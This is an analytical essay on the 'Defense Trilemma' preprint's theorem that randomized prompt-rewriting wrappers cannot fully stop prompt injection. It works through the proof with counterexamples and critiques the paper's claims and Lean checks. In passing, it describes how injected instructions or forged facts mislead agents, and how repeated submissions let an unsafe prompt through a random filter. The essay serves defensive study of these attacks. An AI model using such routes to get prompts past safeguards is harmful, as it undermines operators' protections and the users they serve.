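# The stochastic defense impossibility theorem: what it proves about randomized safety wrappers and when it applies

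## The source paper and the setting it assumes

The stochastic defense impossibility theorem applies to filters that rewrite a prompt, with some randomness, before a language model reads it. If such a filter leaves the average safety score of every safe prompt unchanged, and that average varies continuously from prompt to prompt, then at least one prompt has an average score exactly at the threshold between safe and unsafe. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues), a preprint first posted in April 2026, states this result as Theorem 9.2.

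The preprint is about prompt injection, an attack in which text that reaches a model contains instructions the model's operator never meant it to follow. A user may type the text, or it may be hidden in a web page the model opens. A common defense is to put a wrapper between the text and the model. Bhatt and colleagues name classifiers that flag suspicious prompts, filters that catch unsafe answers, and pipelines that rewrite prompts according to written principles. They prove that, under certain conditions, no wrapper of this sort can remove the vulnerability completely.

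The paper's corresponding author, Manish Bhatt, lists his affiliation as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. His co-authors come from Amazon Web Services, Cisco and two smaller firms, and they describe the work as independent of their employers. One copy of the paper lists seven authors, while Bhatt and colleagues' citation on the project's website adds an eighth, Joel Andrew Webb. That citation lists no journal or conference, so there is no sign yet of peer review. At least three versions exist. The third was out by 2 May 2026, according to *The Defense Trilemma + NP-Hardness of Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a page of notes on a post by co-author Ken Huang. A later copy of the paper adds live experiments, sixteen references and one more proof file for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. It words Theorem 9.2 the same way as the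 second version.

### Prompts, scores and wrappers

Prompt space, written X, is the set of all inputs the theorem considers, together with a notion of which inputs are close to each other. Each prompt x has a safety score f(x), called alignment deviation in the paper, which measures how far the model's behaviour on x departs from what its operator wants. Higher scores are worse. Prompts that score strictly below a threshold τ are safe, those that score strictly above it are unsafe, and those that score exactly τ make up the boundary. The model enters the mathematics only through f.

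Bhatt and colleagues base one of their counterexamples on a very small example that is enough to follow almost everything in the theorem. Prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the score is f(x) = x, and τ = 0.5. So the prompt 0.3 is safe, 0.8 is unsafe, and the boundary is the single prompt 0.5.

A wrapper defense D takes in a prompt and passes the model either the same prompt or a different one. It is utility-preserving if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, that is, D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ. It is complete if every prompt scores strictly below the threshold after the rewrite, that is, f(D(x)) < τ for all x. Because the inequality is strict, a wrapper that sends even one prompt to the boundary is incomplete, although the boundary isn't part of the unsafe region either.

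The other two conditions come from topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness. A function is continuous if it has no jumps. For any tolerance you set on the output, small enough changes to the input keep the output within it. The score f(x) = x is continuous, but a score of 0 for every prompt below 0.5 and 1 for every prompt from 0.5 upwards is not, because any step down from 0.5, however small, changes the score by a full point. The wrapper must be continuous as well as the score, which means that similar prompts must get similar rewrites.

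A space is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty open pieces. A piece is open if every point in it has some room around it that is still inside the piece. The interval from 0 to 1 is connected. If we cut it at 0.5, for example, the piece that includes 0.5 is not open, because points of the other piece lie arbitrarily close to 0.5. If we instead remove everything strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the remaining numbers form two open pieces with a gap between them, so the space is no longer connected. The theorem also needs the space to be Hausdorff, which means that any two distinct prompts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Any space with an ordinary distance has this property. Real prompts are strings of tokens, and whether they fit this picture is a serious, separate question.

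### The deterministic trilemma

Theorem 9.2 extends a result about deterministic wrappers. Suppose the prompt space is connected, the score is continuous, and at least one prompt is safe and at least one unsafe. Then a continuous wrapper that leaves all safe prompts unchanged must also leave some boundary prompt unchanged (Theorem 4.1). That prompt still scores τ after the defense, so the defense is not complete (Theorem 4.2). Bhatt and colleagues call this the defense trilemma, because a wrapper can have any two of continuity, utility preservation and completeness, but not all three.

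In the small example, a utility-preserving wrapper sends 0.49 to 0.49, 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.4999 to 0.4999. The inputs and outputs both approach 0.5, so a continuous wrapper must send 0.5 to 0.5. Connectedness guarantees that the safe prompts run right up to a boundary like this one, with no gap.

Any two of the three properties are easy to get without the third. The wrapper that sends every prompt at or above 0.5 to 0 preserves utility and is complete, but it is not continuous at 0.5. The wrapper that sends every prompt to 0 is continuous and complete, but it does not preserve utility. If the space is not connected, a wrapper can have all three properties. For example, when 0 and 1 are the only prompts, sending both to 0 satisfies all three.

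The failure that the trilemma guarantees may be very mild. For example, suppose a wrapper leaves prompts up to 0.5 alone and sends any x above 0.5 to 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. This wrapper is continuous, preserves utility, and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one. It fails only on the prompt 0.5, by a margin of zero. The authors grant in their limitations that where behaviour at the threshold is benign, the theorem is "true but harmless".

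The authors prove stronger results under stronger assumptions. A Lipschitz constant is a cap on how fast a function can change per unit of distance. If the score has Lipschitz constant L and the wrapper has Lipschitz constant K, then a prompt at distance δ from the unchanged boundary prompt still scores at least τ − LKδ after the defense. In the example with the folding wrapper, both constants are 1, so the prompt 0.6 must still score at least 0.4, which is exactly its score after the defense. Another theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays strictly unsafe if the score rises away from the boundary faster than the wrapper can compensate. That theorem doesn't apply to the example, and the authors acknowledge that it never applies when the score changes as fast along the path on which the wrapper moves prompts as it does anywhere. Theorem 9.2 carries over only the boundary result,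 so it guarantees one prompt whose average score equals the threshold, but no region around it.

Requiring the wrapper to leave safe prompts unchanged is a strong assumption, and Bhatt and colleagues relax it in two steps. Theorem 4.4 requires only that each safe prompt keep its score, so the wrapper may paraphrase a prompt if the paraphrase is exactly as safe as the original. Theorem 9.2 builds on this version. Theorem 4.5 allows the scores of safe prompts to change by up to ε, in which case some boundary prompt still scores at least τ − ε after the defense.

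The authors describe Theorem 4.5 as showing that the impossibility survives approximate score preservation, which seems too generous. With ε = 0.1, a wrapper could multiply every score up to 0.5 by 0.8 and send every higher score to 0.4. This wrapper is continuous and moves no safe prompt's score by more than 0.1, so the theorem allows it. It is also a complete defense, because every prompt ends up at 0.4 or lower. The theorem actually limits the margin of safety near the boundary, which can't exceed the distortion the designer accepts on safe prompts. Some distortion is unavoidable, though. The authors' only condition for a useful wrapper is that safe prompts keep their scores, exactly or nearly. Without such a condition, a wrapper could send every prompt to one fixed safe prompt.

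### Why randomization looked like a way out

The argument for Theorem 4.1 depends on the wrapper mapping 0.5 to a single output. A randomized defense instead draws its output for each prompt from a probability distribution, so it might leave 0.5 unchanged half the time and replace it with 0 the other half. It need not leave any boundary prompt unchanged every time, so the deterministic theorem doesn't apply to it.

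Randomness also seems to soften the abrupt cutoff of a hard blocklist. A filter can become gradually more likely to block as prompts get worse, so that similar prompts get similar treatment and the worst ones almost never reach the model. Bhatt and colleagues consider this possibility at the start of their section on extensions, along with multi-turn conversations and chains of tools, and conclude that none of these avoids the impossibility result.

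The paper analyzes a randomized defense through its expected score g(x), the average of f over whatever the defense passes on for the prompt x. With the coin toss just described, g(0.5) = 0.25, halfway between 0.5 and 0. Theorem 9.2 assumes that g is continuous and that it equals f on every safe prompt, which is called score preservation. Under those conditions, there is a prompt z with f(z) = g(z) = τ.

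In the small example, the only candidate for z is 0.5, so a defense that tosses this coin there has to break one of the conditions. Either its average drops suddenly at 0.5, or it has already changed the scores of safe prompts just below 0.5. A designer might accept either. The authors call the continuity of g "a nontrivial assumption" and note that the theorem doesn't apply to a defense whose probability of rejection jumps.

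### What the authors exclude

Bhatt and colleagues list the limits of their theorems in the introduction, and *Limitations & Counter-examples*, a page on the project's website, adds reasons. The theorems do not rule out safety by means of:

- training-time alignment, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the model and leaves the prompt alone
- changes to the model's architecture, which are not wrappers either
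- discontinuous defenses, such as hard blocklists, keyword filters and classifiers that give a discrete verdict
- output filters, which act on the model's answer, whereas D acts on the prompt
- ensembles of defenses and human review, since neither is a single continuous wrapper
- thresholds that adapt to the prompt, since the framework keeps τ fixed
- systems of several components that can reject or redirect a prompt.

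The list is long and includes much of what the paper's introduction presents as current practice. It names output filters and classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict. Of the defenses the paper opens with, only the rewriting pipeline fits the theorem without further argument, and only if its rewrites vary continuously.

The exclusion of systems that reject prompts is less clear than the rest, because the authors give two different reasons for it. In the paper, the reason is that these systems don't preserve utility on every prompt. On the website, it is that a system that aborts produces no output in X. The second reason doesn't exclude a filter that replaces a blocked prompt with a fixed harmless one. For the user, this is much like a refusal, but the filter still maps prompts to prompts, so it stays inside the framework. Whether the theorem limits it depends on whether the filter is continuous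 and how it treats safe prompts.

The authors also write in *Limitations & Counter-examples* that, within the class they study, adding randomization makes the impossibility harder to escape and "never easier". Their remark on Theorem 9.2 implies that this can hold only while the average score stays continuous.

### How others have restated the result

In their broader impact statement, Bhatt and colleagues warn against taking the theorems to mean that defending language models is futile. Commentators have followed this warning to varying degrees. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* presents the trilemma as "a narrower theorem" about continuous, utility-preserving wrappers and repeats most of the exclusions. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a 16 June commentary on defences for the coding tool Codex CLI, begins by claiming that two teams have formally proved that prompt injection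 in AI agents cannot be fully solved. This claim goes well beyond Theorem 4.2 and also beyond Theorem 9.2, though the commentary names the class of wrappers soon afterwards. The notes on Huang's post include the continuity and connectedness conditions but confuse the logic by treating continuity as both a premise and one of the properties that cannot coexist.

The second of the "two proofs" is a different argument. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider an attacker who supplies a false fact, such as a forged sender, that would make the requested action appropriate if it were true. An agent that cannot check the fact must either act on it and sometimes obey an attacker, or refuse and sometimes block a legitimate request. They call their main argument informal and prove in an appendix the part they can express mathematically. The difficulty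 comes from what the agent cannot verify, not from the shape of prompt space. The argument therefore does not support the trilemma's assumptions, and a defense that escapes the trilemma by being discontinuous may still face this difficulty.

Searches of preprint servers and the open web found no published reply to Bhatt and colleagues and no paper that cites them, but the searches did not include a citation index, so a citation is quite possible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit on guards that inspect a model's outputs, but its discussion of related impossibility results does not mention the trilemma. It considers models that could output any string of finite length. For such a model, a computer program can stop all the forbidden outputs and none of the permitted ones if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids.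 If no such algorithm exists, every randomized guard gives the wrong verdict on some output with probability at least one half. The result needs no notion of nearness between prompts.

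## What the theorem proves, step by step

Theorem 9.2 applies to a connected Hausdorff space X of prompts and a continuous function f, with at least one safe prompt and at least one unsafe prompt. It states that if a randomized defense has a continuous expected score g, and g(x) = f(x) for every safe prompt x, then some prompt z has f(z) = g(z) = τ.

The expected score has to exist for this to make sense, which it does whenever the scores have an upper and a lower limit.

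### The proof

Bhatt and colleagues prove the theorem in a few lines, using the closure of the safe region. The closure consists of the safe prompts and every prompt that has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. In the example with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, the safe region is every number from 0 up to but not including 0.5, and its closure adds 0.5. The full argument has five steps.

1. Let h(x) = g(x) − f(x), which is the change the defense makes to the average score of x. Since f and g are both continuous, so is h.
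2. Score preservation means that h(x) = 0 for every safe x.
3. It follows that h is 0 on the whole closure. Suppose h(z) were 0.1 at some z in the closure. By continuity, h would be above 0 at every prompt close enough to z. But some of those prompts are safe, and h is 0 there.
4. The closure contains at least one prompt z that is not safe. The safe region is open, because a small enough change to a prompt that scores below τ leaves it below τ. If the closure added nothing to the safe region, every other prompt would have some room around it free of safe prompts, so the remaining prompts would form an open piece as well. Neither piece is empty, so together they would split X in two, and X is connected.
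5. This z scores exactly τ. It isn't safe, so f(z) is at least τ. It has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, so by continuity f(z) is at most τ. And since h(z) = 0, g(z) = τ too.

The argument proves slightly more than the theorem states, because it applies to every prompt that the closure adds to the safe region. But it doesn't apply to every boundary prompt. Suppose the score rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, stays flat until x = 0.7 and then rises again. All the prompts from 0.5 to 0.7 are on the boundary, but only 0.5 has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. A defense can lower the average score of the prompt at x = 0.6 by any amount, provided that g stays continuous.

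None of the five steps uses the Hausdorff condition. The deterministic theorem needs it because its proof compares each prompt x with D(x), and the set of prompts where the two are equal might not be closed in a space that isn't Hausdorff. *The Five-Step Boundary Proof*, a page on the Defense Trilemma website, says that without the condition "the entire argument collapses". The proof of Theorem 9.2 compares only the numbers g(x) and f(x), so it doesn't require distinct prompts to have disjoint neighbourhoods.

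An artificial space shows the difference. It consists of the numbers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 replaced by two copies that each have the same neighboring numbers on either side. A wrapper that only swaps the two copies is continuous and changes no safe prompt, but it changes every boundary prompt, so the conclusion of Theorem 4.1 is false in this space. Theorem 9.2 still holds because both copies keep their score of 0.5 when swapped.

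The proof also doesn't require an unsafe prompt. Step 4 only needs a prompt that is not safe, and one that scores exactly τ is enough. Bhatt and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini's score peaked at 0.50, which was also the threshold, so the model had no unsafe prompts. They conclude that their theorems predict no failure for it. But if some prompt really scores exactly 0.50 and the other conditions hold, the conclusion of Theorem 9.2 holds for GPT-5-Mini as well. That conclusion can't be very strong if it applies to a model with no unsafe prompts.

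### Touching the threshold without crossing it

The paper contains no worked example of a randomized defense, so the examples from here on are not its authors' own.

The wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.5) leaves every prompt up to 0.5 unchanged and replaces every higher one with 0.5. The theorem covers it because a deterministic wrapper is a randomized defense that gives one output probability 1. Its expected score is g(x) = min(x, 0.5), which is continuous and equals f on every safe prompt. All the hypotheses hold, and the z that the theorem guarantees is 0.5, but no output scores above 0.5.

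The same thing can happen when the defense is actually random. Suppose it again leaves prompts up to 0.5 unchanged, but for any x above 0.5 draws its output uniformly between 1 − x and 0.5. The expected score is then 0.75 − x/2, which falls smoothly from 0.5 to 0.25 as x rises from 0.5 to 1. This defense also meets every hypothesis and never passes on an unsafe prompt.

So the expected score must reach the threshold but need not exceed it. Reaching it counts as failure only because "safe" is defined as strictly below τ. If an operator also counted prompts that score exactly τ as safe, both of these defenses would make every output safe while leaving every safe prompt unchanged. The proof would fail at step 4, because the set of prompts scoring τ or less is already closed. It is hard to think of a measurement of a model's behaviour that could tell a score of 0.5 from one of 0.49999, so the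 distinction by itself has little practical importance.

The theorem rules out a margin of safety, since a defense cannot hold every average below, say, 0.45, but this can be shown without the theorem. On a connected space with a continuous score, there are safe prompts with scores arbitrarily close to τ, and score preservation keeps their averages there, whether or not g is continuous. The continuity of g adds that g equals τ exactly at some prompt.

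### Certain or sometimes unsafe

Bhatt and colleagues follow the theorem with a remark they call the stochastic dichotomy. At the prompt z, the output either scores exactly τ with probability 1 or scores above τ with positive probability.

This is correct. If the output at z never scored above τ, any chance of scoring below τ would pull the average below τ. Since the average is exactly τ, there would be no such chance.

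For an example of the second possibility, let the prompts be all real numbers, since some outputs would fall outside the interval from 0 to 1. Again let f(x) = x, and let the defense output x + 0.1 or x − 0.1 with equal chance. The average score is g(x) = x, so the defense preserves scores. At x = 0.5 it outputs 0.6 half the time. It can also make safe prompts away from the boundary unsafe. For example, it turns 0.45 into 0.55 half the time, although the average score is still 0.45. Score preservation for a randomized defense is therefore a much weaker condition than leaving safe prompts unchanged.

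The paper then interprets the dichotomy to mean that a defense whose output is certain to score τ "is deterministic at z". *Stochastic Impossibility*, the website's page on Theorem 9.2, likewise says that such a defense "collapses to a deterministic choice at z". This doesn't follow, because only the score has to be certain. The defense may still choose at random among several prompts that all score τ.

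A square of prompts can show this, unlike the small example, which has only one boundary prompt. Let each prompt be a pair of numbers (a, b), both between 0 and 1, with score a. The defense caps a at 0.5 and draws a fresh b at random. Its expected score is min(a, 0.5), so it meets every hypothesis of the theorem. At any boundary prompt, the output is random but always scores 0.5. A rewriter that picks at random among equally risky paraphrases would behave the same way.

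This undermines the paper's argument that randomization makes the problem "strictly harder" because a truly random defense must sometimes make a boundary prompt worse. The defense on the square is truly random and never makes anything worse. More generally, every deterministic wrapper is a special case of a randomized defense, so allowing randomization only adds options and can't make the best available defense worse.

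Even where the output at z is sometimes unsafe, the theorem sets no minimum on how often this happens or how bad it is. If the real-line example used 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the unsafe output would exceed the threshold by only 0.0001. Unsafe outputs can also be rare. If the defense adds 0.5 to the prompt one time in a thousand and otherwise subtracts 0.5/999, about 0.0005, the average is still exactly x, but at 0.5 the output is unsafe only 0.1% of the time.

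We can calculate a minimum for the share of unsafe outputs if we know something about how the defense lowers scores. The average score at z equals τ, so the amounts by which scores exceed τ and fall short of it must balance on average. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that τ = 0.5, and that one time in five the defense replaces z with a prompt that scores 0. The shortfall then averages at least 0.1. A score can exceed τ by at most 0.5, so at least one output in five must be unsafe to balance that shortfall.

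Few designers would build such a filter. A more natural filter either passes a prompt unchanged or replaces it with a safer one, so it can never produce a score above τ at z. By the dichotomy, it must then produce τ with certainty, so it passes z unchanged every time.

### What an average score hides

The theorem uses only the expected score of a randomized defense, which can be a poor guide to risk. In the small example from before, suppose a filter leaves prompts up to 0.5 alone. For any x above 0.5, it substitutes the prompt 0 with probability 1 − 0.5/x and otherwise lets x through. The expected score is then x times the pass probability 0.5/x, or 0.5.

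This filter has exactly the same g as the wrapper min(x, 0.5), but the two are very different for an operator:

| Prompt | Expected score, either defense | Chance of an unsafe output, min(x, 0.5) | Chance of an unsafe output, random filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

The worst prompt in the space gets through the random filter half the time. An attacker who can submit it ten times, with a fresh draw each time, has a more than 99.9% chance of getting it through at least once, even though the average score never rises above the threshold.

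By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative score reaches a level t is at most the average score divided by t. If the average is 0.5, the chance of a score of 0.8 or higher is therefore at most 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. To guarantee from the average alone that a prompt's output scores 0.5 or higher at most 1% of the time, a designer would need an average of 0.005 or less.

An operator can avoid this problem by choosing a different score. If f(x) is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to x, then g(x) is the probability of a harmful answer once the defense is in place, and the average is the number the operator cares about. The filter above then lets the prompt 0.8 through 62.5% of the time, and the model answers harmfully in 80% of those cases, so the overall risk is 50%. With a stricter threshold of one in a thousand, Theorem 9.2 would guarantee that some prompt keeps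 a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer, but not that any prompt has a higher chance.

The README in Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues' (2026) code repository, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, summarizes the result as "randomization fails in expectation". That is fair if "fails" means reaching τ at one prompt, but it does not imply that attacks succeed often or rarely.

### What the machine check covers

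The authors also checked their theorems in Lean. According to *Lean Dependency Graph*, another page on the website, the proofs fill 46 files, contain no "sorry" (Lean's marker for a gap in a proof) and rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. There is little reason to doubt the deduction, which is also short enough to check by hand. It is more important to know which statement Lean checked.

The version of Theorem 9.2 printed in *Stochastic Impossibility* takes a connected Hausdorff space X, two functions f and g from X to the real numbers, and a number τ. It assumes that:

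- f and g are continuous
- g(x) = f(x) whenever f(x) < τ
- some prompt scores below τ and some prompt scores above it.

The Lean theorem concludes that some z has f(z) = τ and g(z) = τ. This statement contains no defense, probability distribution or average. A comment above the code describes how the randomized defense reduces to the function g, but Lean doesn't check comments. The machine check therefore covers only the deduction about two continuous functions, and the reader has to check the model of a defense.

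By contrast, the Lean statements of the deterministic results in *T1 · Boundary Fixation* and *Multi-Turn Impossibility* include the wrapper D as a map from prompts to prompts. The *Multi-Turn Impossibility* statement comes from the same Lean file as the stochastic theorem.

The stochastic result does not follow from the "meta-theorem" as stated, although *Theorems*, the website's index of results, presents that theorem as implying the deterministic, discrete and stochastic results. The Lean statement in *Meta-Theorem* concerns a map D that sends each prompt to one prompt, and its corollary is that D leaves some non-safe prompt unchanged. The defense that outputs x ± 0.1 satisfies Theorem 9.2 but leaves no prompt unchanged. The stochastic result follows instead from similar reasoning about the prompts where h is 0.

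The Lean statement applies well beyond wrappers, because g can be any continuous function that agrees with f on safe prompts. For example, g(x) could be the average score of the model's answers to x after output filtering, or a retrained model's score on x. If g meets the conditions, it equals τ somewhere.

The authors exclude output filters because a wrapper acts on inputs, a reason they repeat in *Formal Framework*, but the Lean version of Theorem 9.2 doesn't depend on this distinction. It applies only if the method leaves the scores of safe prompts exactly as they were. Retraining is unlikely to do so, because it changes the model's behaviour on many kinds of prompts. An output filter may also change those scores. Suppose f(x) is again the probability of a harmful answer, τ is 0.5, and a filter catches 60% of harmful answers whatever the prompt. Then g(x) = 0.4 × f(x), which is continuous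 and never exceeds 0.4. The theorem doesn't cover this filter because it makes safe prompts safer too, and the score preservation condition rules out any change to their scores, even an improvement.

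## Whether prompts form a connected space with a continuous score

Theorem 9.2 applies to real prompts only if they form a connected space on which the safety score is continuous. Users send text, and text can't meet both conditions, however we define closeness between texts. The vectors that a model computes with can meet both, but then the prompt z may be one that no user can send.

### Text

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. We can list all possible prompts, starting with those of one token, then those of two, and so on. A set we can list this way is countable. The numbers between 0 and 1 are not countable, because any list of them leaves some out.

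If the score is continuous and one prompt scores 0.3 and another 0.8, the space of prompts can't be connected under any notion of closeness. There are only countably many prompts, so they have only countably many scores, and some number c between 0.3 and 0.8 isn't the score of any prompt. Because the score is continuous, the prompts that score below c form an open set, and so do the prompts that score above c. Neither set is empty, they don't overlap, and together they contain every prompt, so the space is disconnected.

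A continuous score on a connected countable space must therefore give every prompt the same value. The theorem needs at least one safe and one unsafe prompt, so no notion of closeness on text can satisfy its hypotheses. This argument isn't in the paper.

A countable set, such as the set of all texts, can form a connected space. *A universal coregular countable second-countable space* (2020) mentions many countable Hausdorff spaces that are connected. A standard example is the Golomb space, which consists of the positive integers with closeness defined by arithmetic progressions. We could number all texts and give them the same structure, but then every continuous score would be constant.

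More ordinary notions of closeness make the space of texts completely disconnected. Edit distance, for example, is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or change to turn one text into another. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so each text is an open set by itself. Every function on text is then continuous, including a blocklist whose output changes after a single edit.

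The two-prompt space mentioned earlier (Counterexample C.1 in Bhatt et al.) is disconnected in the same way, which is why a wrapper on it can have all three properties of the trilemma.

Such a wrapper also exists for all text that fits in a model's context window, the longest input the model accepts. There are finitely many such texts, so there is a gap between the highest safe score and τ. A wrapper that leaves every safe text unchanged and replaces every other text with one fixed safe text preserves utility and is complete. It is also continuous under any notion of closeness that makes the score continuous, because the gap puts the unchanged and replaced texts in two separate open sets. C.1 therefore describes the ordinary situation for text.

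On a connected space, the trilemma rules out such a wrapper even if the designer knows every score. It doesn't rule one out on text, though building one would still require knowing which texts are unsafe.

### Embeddings

A model begins by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. If each embedding has d numbers, a prompt of n tokens is a point in a space of n × d dimensions. If we allow every point in this space, not only those that come from text, prompts of the same length form a connected space, because a straight line joins any two of them. Prompts of different lengths form separate pieces, because changing the numbers gradually can't turn ten embeddings into eleven.

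The gaps between prompt lengths don't help a defender much, because the theorem can apply to prompts of a single length. If any one length has both safe and unsafe prompts, z exists.

Whether the score is continuous depends on how the model picks its words. From the embeddings, a typical model computes a probability for each possible next token, and each step of that computation is continuous. (Models that send each token through a few selected sub-networks are an exception, because the selection can switch abruptly.) Suppose the model draws its reply at random from these probabilities and the reply has a maximum length. If P(r | x) is the probability of reply r to prompt x, and s(r) is the score a judge gives that reply, the expected score is

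f(x) = Σ P(r | x) s(r), summed over all possible replies r.

Each P(r | x) is a product of continuous functions, and there are finitely many replies, so f is continuous. But the judge must score the reply alone, because most points in the space are not text that the judge could read as a request.

With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, the score can jump. Suppose every reply begins with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and a reply is harmful exactly when it begins with "Sure". When the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.499 to 0.501, the expected score rises by 0.002 under sampling but jumps from 0 to 1 under greedy decoding. If τ = 0.5, no prompt scores exactly τ under greedy decoding, so the theorem's conclusion is false for this model. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens can cause similar but usually smaller jumps.

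The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. If the model's raw score for one option exceeds its raw score for the other by Δ, the first option has probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)) at temperature T. Raising that probability from 10% to 90% requires Δ to increase by about 4.4 at temperature 1, but only by about 0.44 at temperature 0.1. The prompt's score remains continuous at every temperature above zero, but at low temperatures the band of prompts with intermediate scores is very thin.

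Even when the theorem applies to embeddings, z need not correspond to any text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 texts of ten tokens, but these are still isolated points, and the boundary can pass between them without touching any. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware could feed it the vectors for z directly, but they could also remove the wrapper.

The space is also an idealization because a real computer can store only finitely many vectors. A 16-bit number, for example, has at most 65,536 possible values. For many purposes this makes no difference, but it matters more for a claim that one exact point exists than for most other claims.

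### The map in the paper's experiments

Bhatt and colleagues' experiments use a square as the prompt space, rather than text or embeddings. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt asks for unsafe content, and the other measures how much it invokes authority. They divide the square into 25 × 25 cells. A square is connected, but two prompts with the same coordinates can get quite different scores, so the score may not be a function on the square.

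Their largest live run, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a threshold of 0.5, filled 82 of the 625 cells, and 66 of those 82 were unsafe. The steepest slope between two cells was 23.63. If each axis runs from 0 to 1, a cell is 0.04 wide, so the score changes by about 0.95, almost its full range, from one cell to the next.

The boundary cell that came closest to the threshold missed it by 0.375. The paper attributes this to the coarse grid and says the gap vanishes as the grid gets finer. It would vanish if the score were continuous, but a jump in the score would look the same at this resolution, so the data can't show whether the score is continuous.

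The paper also simulates wrappers that move unsafe cells a limited number of steps. With a reach of one step, 55 cells stayed above the threshold, and with a reach of eight steps, none did. It classifies these wrappers as discontinuous, so the result doesn't contradict its theorems, but it illustrates how much easier the task is on a finite set of prompts.

### Rewriters that output text

Most wrappers pass text to the model. Suppose a deterministic wrapper accepts any point in the embedding space for prompts of a fixed length and always outputs a text. If the wrapper is continuous, it must output the same text for every prompt. Texts are isolated from each other, so the prompts that produce any one text form an open set, and a connected space can't be divided into two or more disjoint, nonempty open sets. Theorem 4.1 therefore can't cover any useful deterministic wrapper of this kind.

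A randomized rewriter's probabilities can shift gradually from one text to another, as they can in a language model that paraphrases prompts by sampling. Continuity is therefore a more natural assumption in Theorem 9.2 than in the deterministic theorem.

But the guarantee may still have no consequence for users. For example, the prompt space could be the interval from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, where only the points 0 and 1 are real texts. For any x, the rewriter outputs text 1 with probability min(x, 1 − x) and text 0 otherwise. Its expected score is min(x, 1 − x), which is continuous and equals f(x) whenever x is below 0.5. All the hypotheses of Theorem 9.2 hold, and the expected score reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5. But the rewriter is perfect on the two prompts a user can type, because it always leaves text 0 alone and always replaces text 1 with text 0.

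### The bridge from text to a continuous space

*Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)*, a page on the authors' website, addresses the objection that language models are discrete. It argues that the theorem still applies because of their Theorem 8.1.

This theorem uses the Tietze extension theorem, a standard result that a continuous real-valued function on a closed subset of a normal space extends to a continuous function on the whole space. Every space with an ordinary distance is normal. Any finite set of tested prompts in such a space is closed, and any scores on it are continuous. So if the tested prompts lie in a connected space with a distance, some continuous score on the whole space agrees with every measurement. If the tests found both safe and unsafe prompts, this score meets the boundary theorem's conditions on the score.

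That is correct, but it extends only the score. The theorem also requires a continuous wrapper that leaves every safe point unchanged, including the points that aren't text, and testing a wrapper on text can't show that it does this.

For example, suppose the two texts are again at 0 and 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, and let D(x) = x(1 − x). This wrapper leaves text 0 unchanged and sends text 1 to 0. It is continuous and complete on the entire interval, since its outputs never score above 0.25. It fails to preserve utility only at points between the two texts, such as 0.3, which it changes to 0.21. Users could never notice this failure because they can submit only the two texts.

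The defender can also use Tietze's theorem. Texts of a given length are points in embedding space. If at least one of them is safe, we can define a wrapper on these points that leaves the safe texts unchanged and sends all the others to one fixed safe text. Applying Tietze's theorem to each coordinate of the output extends this to a continuous wrapper on the whole space. By the trilemma, the extended wrapper must fail somewhere if the score is continuous, but it fails only at points that aren't text.

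*From Discrete to Continuous* states that any continuous model consistent with finitely many observations "inherits the continuous impossibility". The claim holds only for wrappers that also meet the theorem's conditions between the observations.

*Formal Framework* argues separately that production systems are "effectively continuous on the relevant subspace", but doesn't specify the subspace. Its examples are tokenizers that vary continuously with edits, classifiers with a continuous output, and rewrites based on embeddings. The tokenizer is a poor example. It is continuous on text under edit distance only because every function is, and on a connected space a continuous map to token sequences would have to be constant. A classifier may well compute a continuous number, but a filter that compares this number with a cutoff still makes an abrupt decision. The embedding-based rewrite is the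 most plausible example, provided it passes its vectors to the model without converting them back into text.

### The discrete theorem

Theorem 8.3 is an attempt to do without topology. It concerns a finite set of prompts, some safe and some unsafe, and a wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged. If the wrapper is injective, meaning that different prompts always get different outputs, then every unsafe prompt still scores at least τ after wrapping. A complete wrapper therefore cannot be injective.

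Suppose the wrapper replaces an unsafe prompt u with a safe prompt v. Because v is safe, the wrapper leaves it unchanged, so u and v both reach the model as v.

Once the wrapper replaces an attack with a harmless prompt, the model receives the same input as if the user had sent the harmless prompt, which is what a defender wants. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of injectivity is "not a failure of the defense" and describe it as the way the defense works. They sensibly conclude that any logging or attack detection has to examine the prompt before the wrapper changes it.

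On a finite set, the result doesn't need the utility condition. A complete wrapper sends all prompts into the smaller set of safe prompts, so at least two different prompts must share an output. A filter that replaces a million different attacks with the same harmless prompt is far from injective, but that doesn't make it less safe.

*Discrete Impossibility* nevertheless states that the discrete dilemma "proves the same impossibility on finite sets" and calls it a sanity check, on the grounds that the counting argument should fail if the continuous result were an artifact of topology. But the trilemma says that a continuous wrapper can't be both utility-preserving and complete, whereas Theorem 8.3 allows a wrapper to be both. For text under edit distance, such a wrapper is also continuous, so the discrete theorem doesn't rule out the exception it was meant to rule out.

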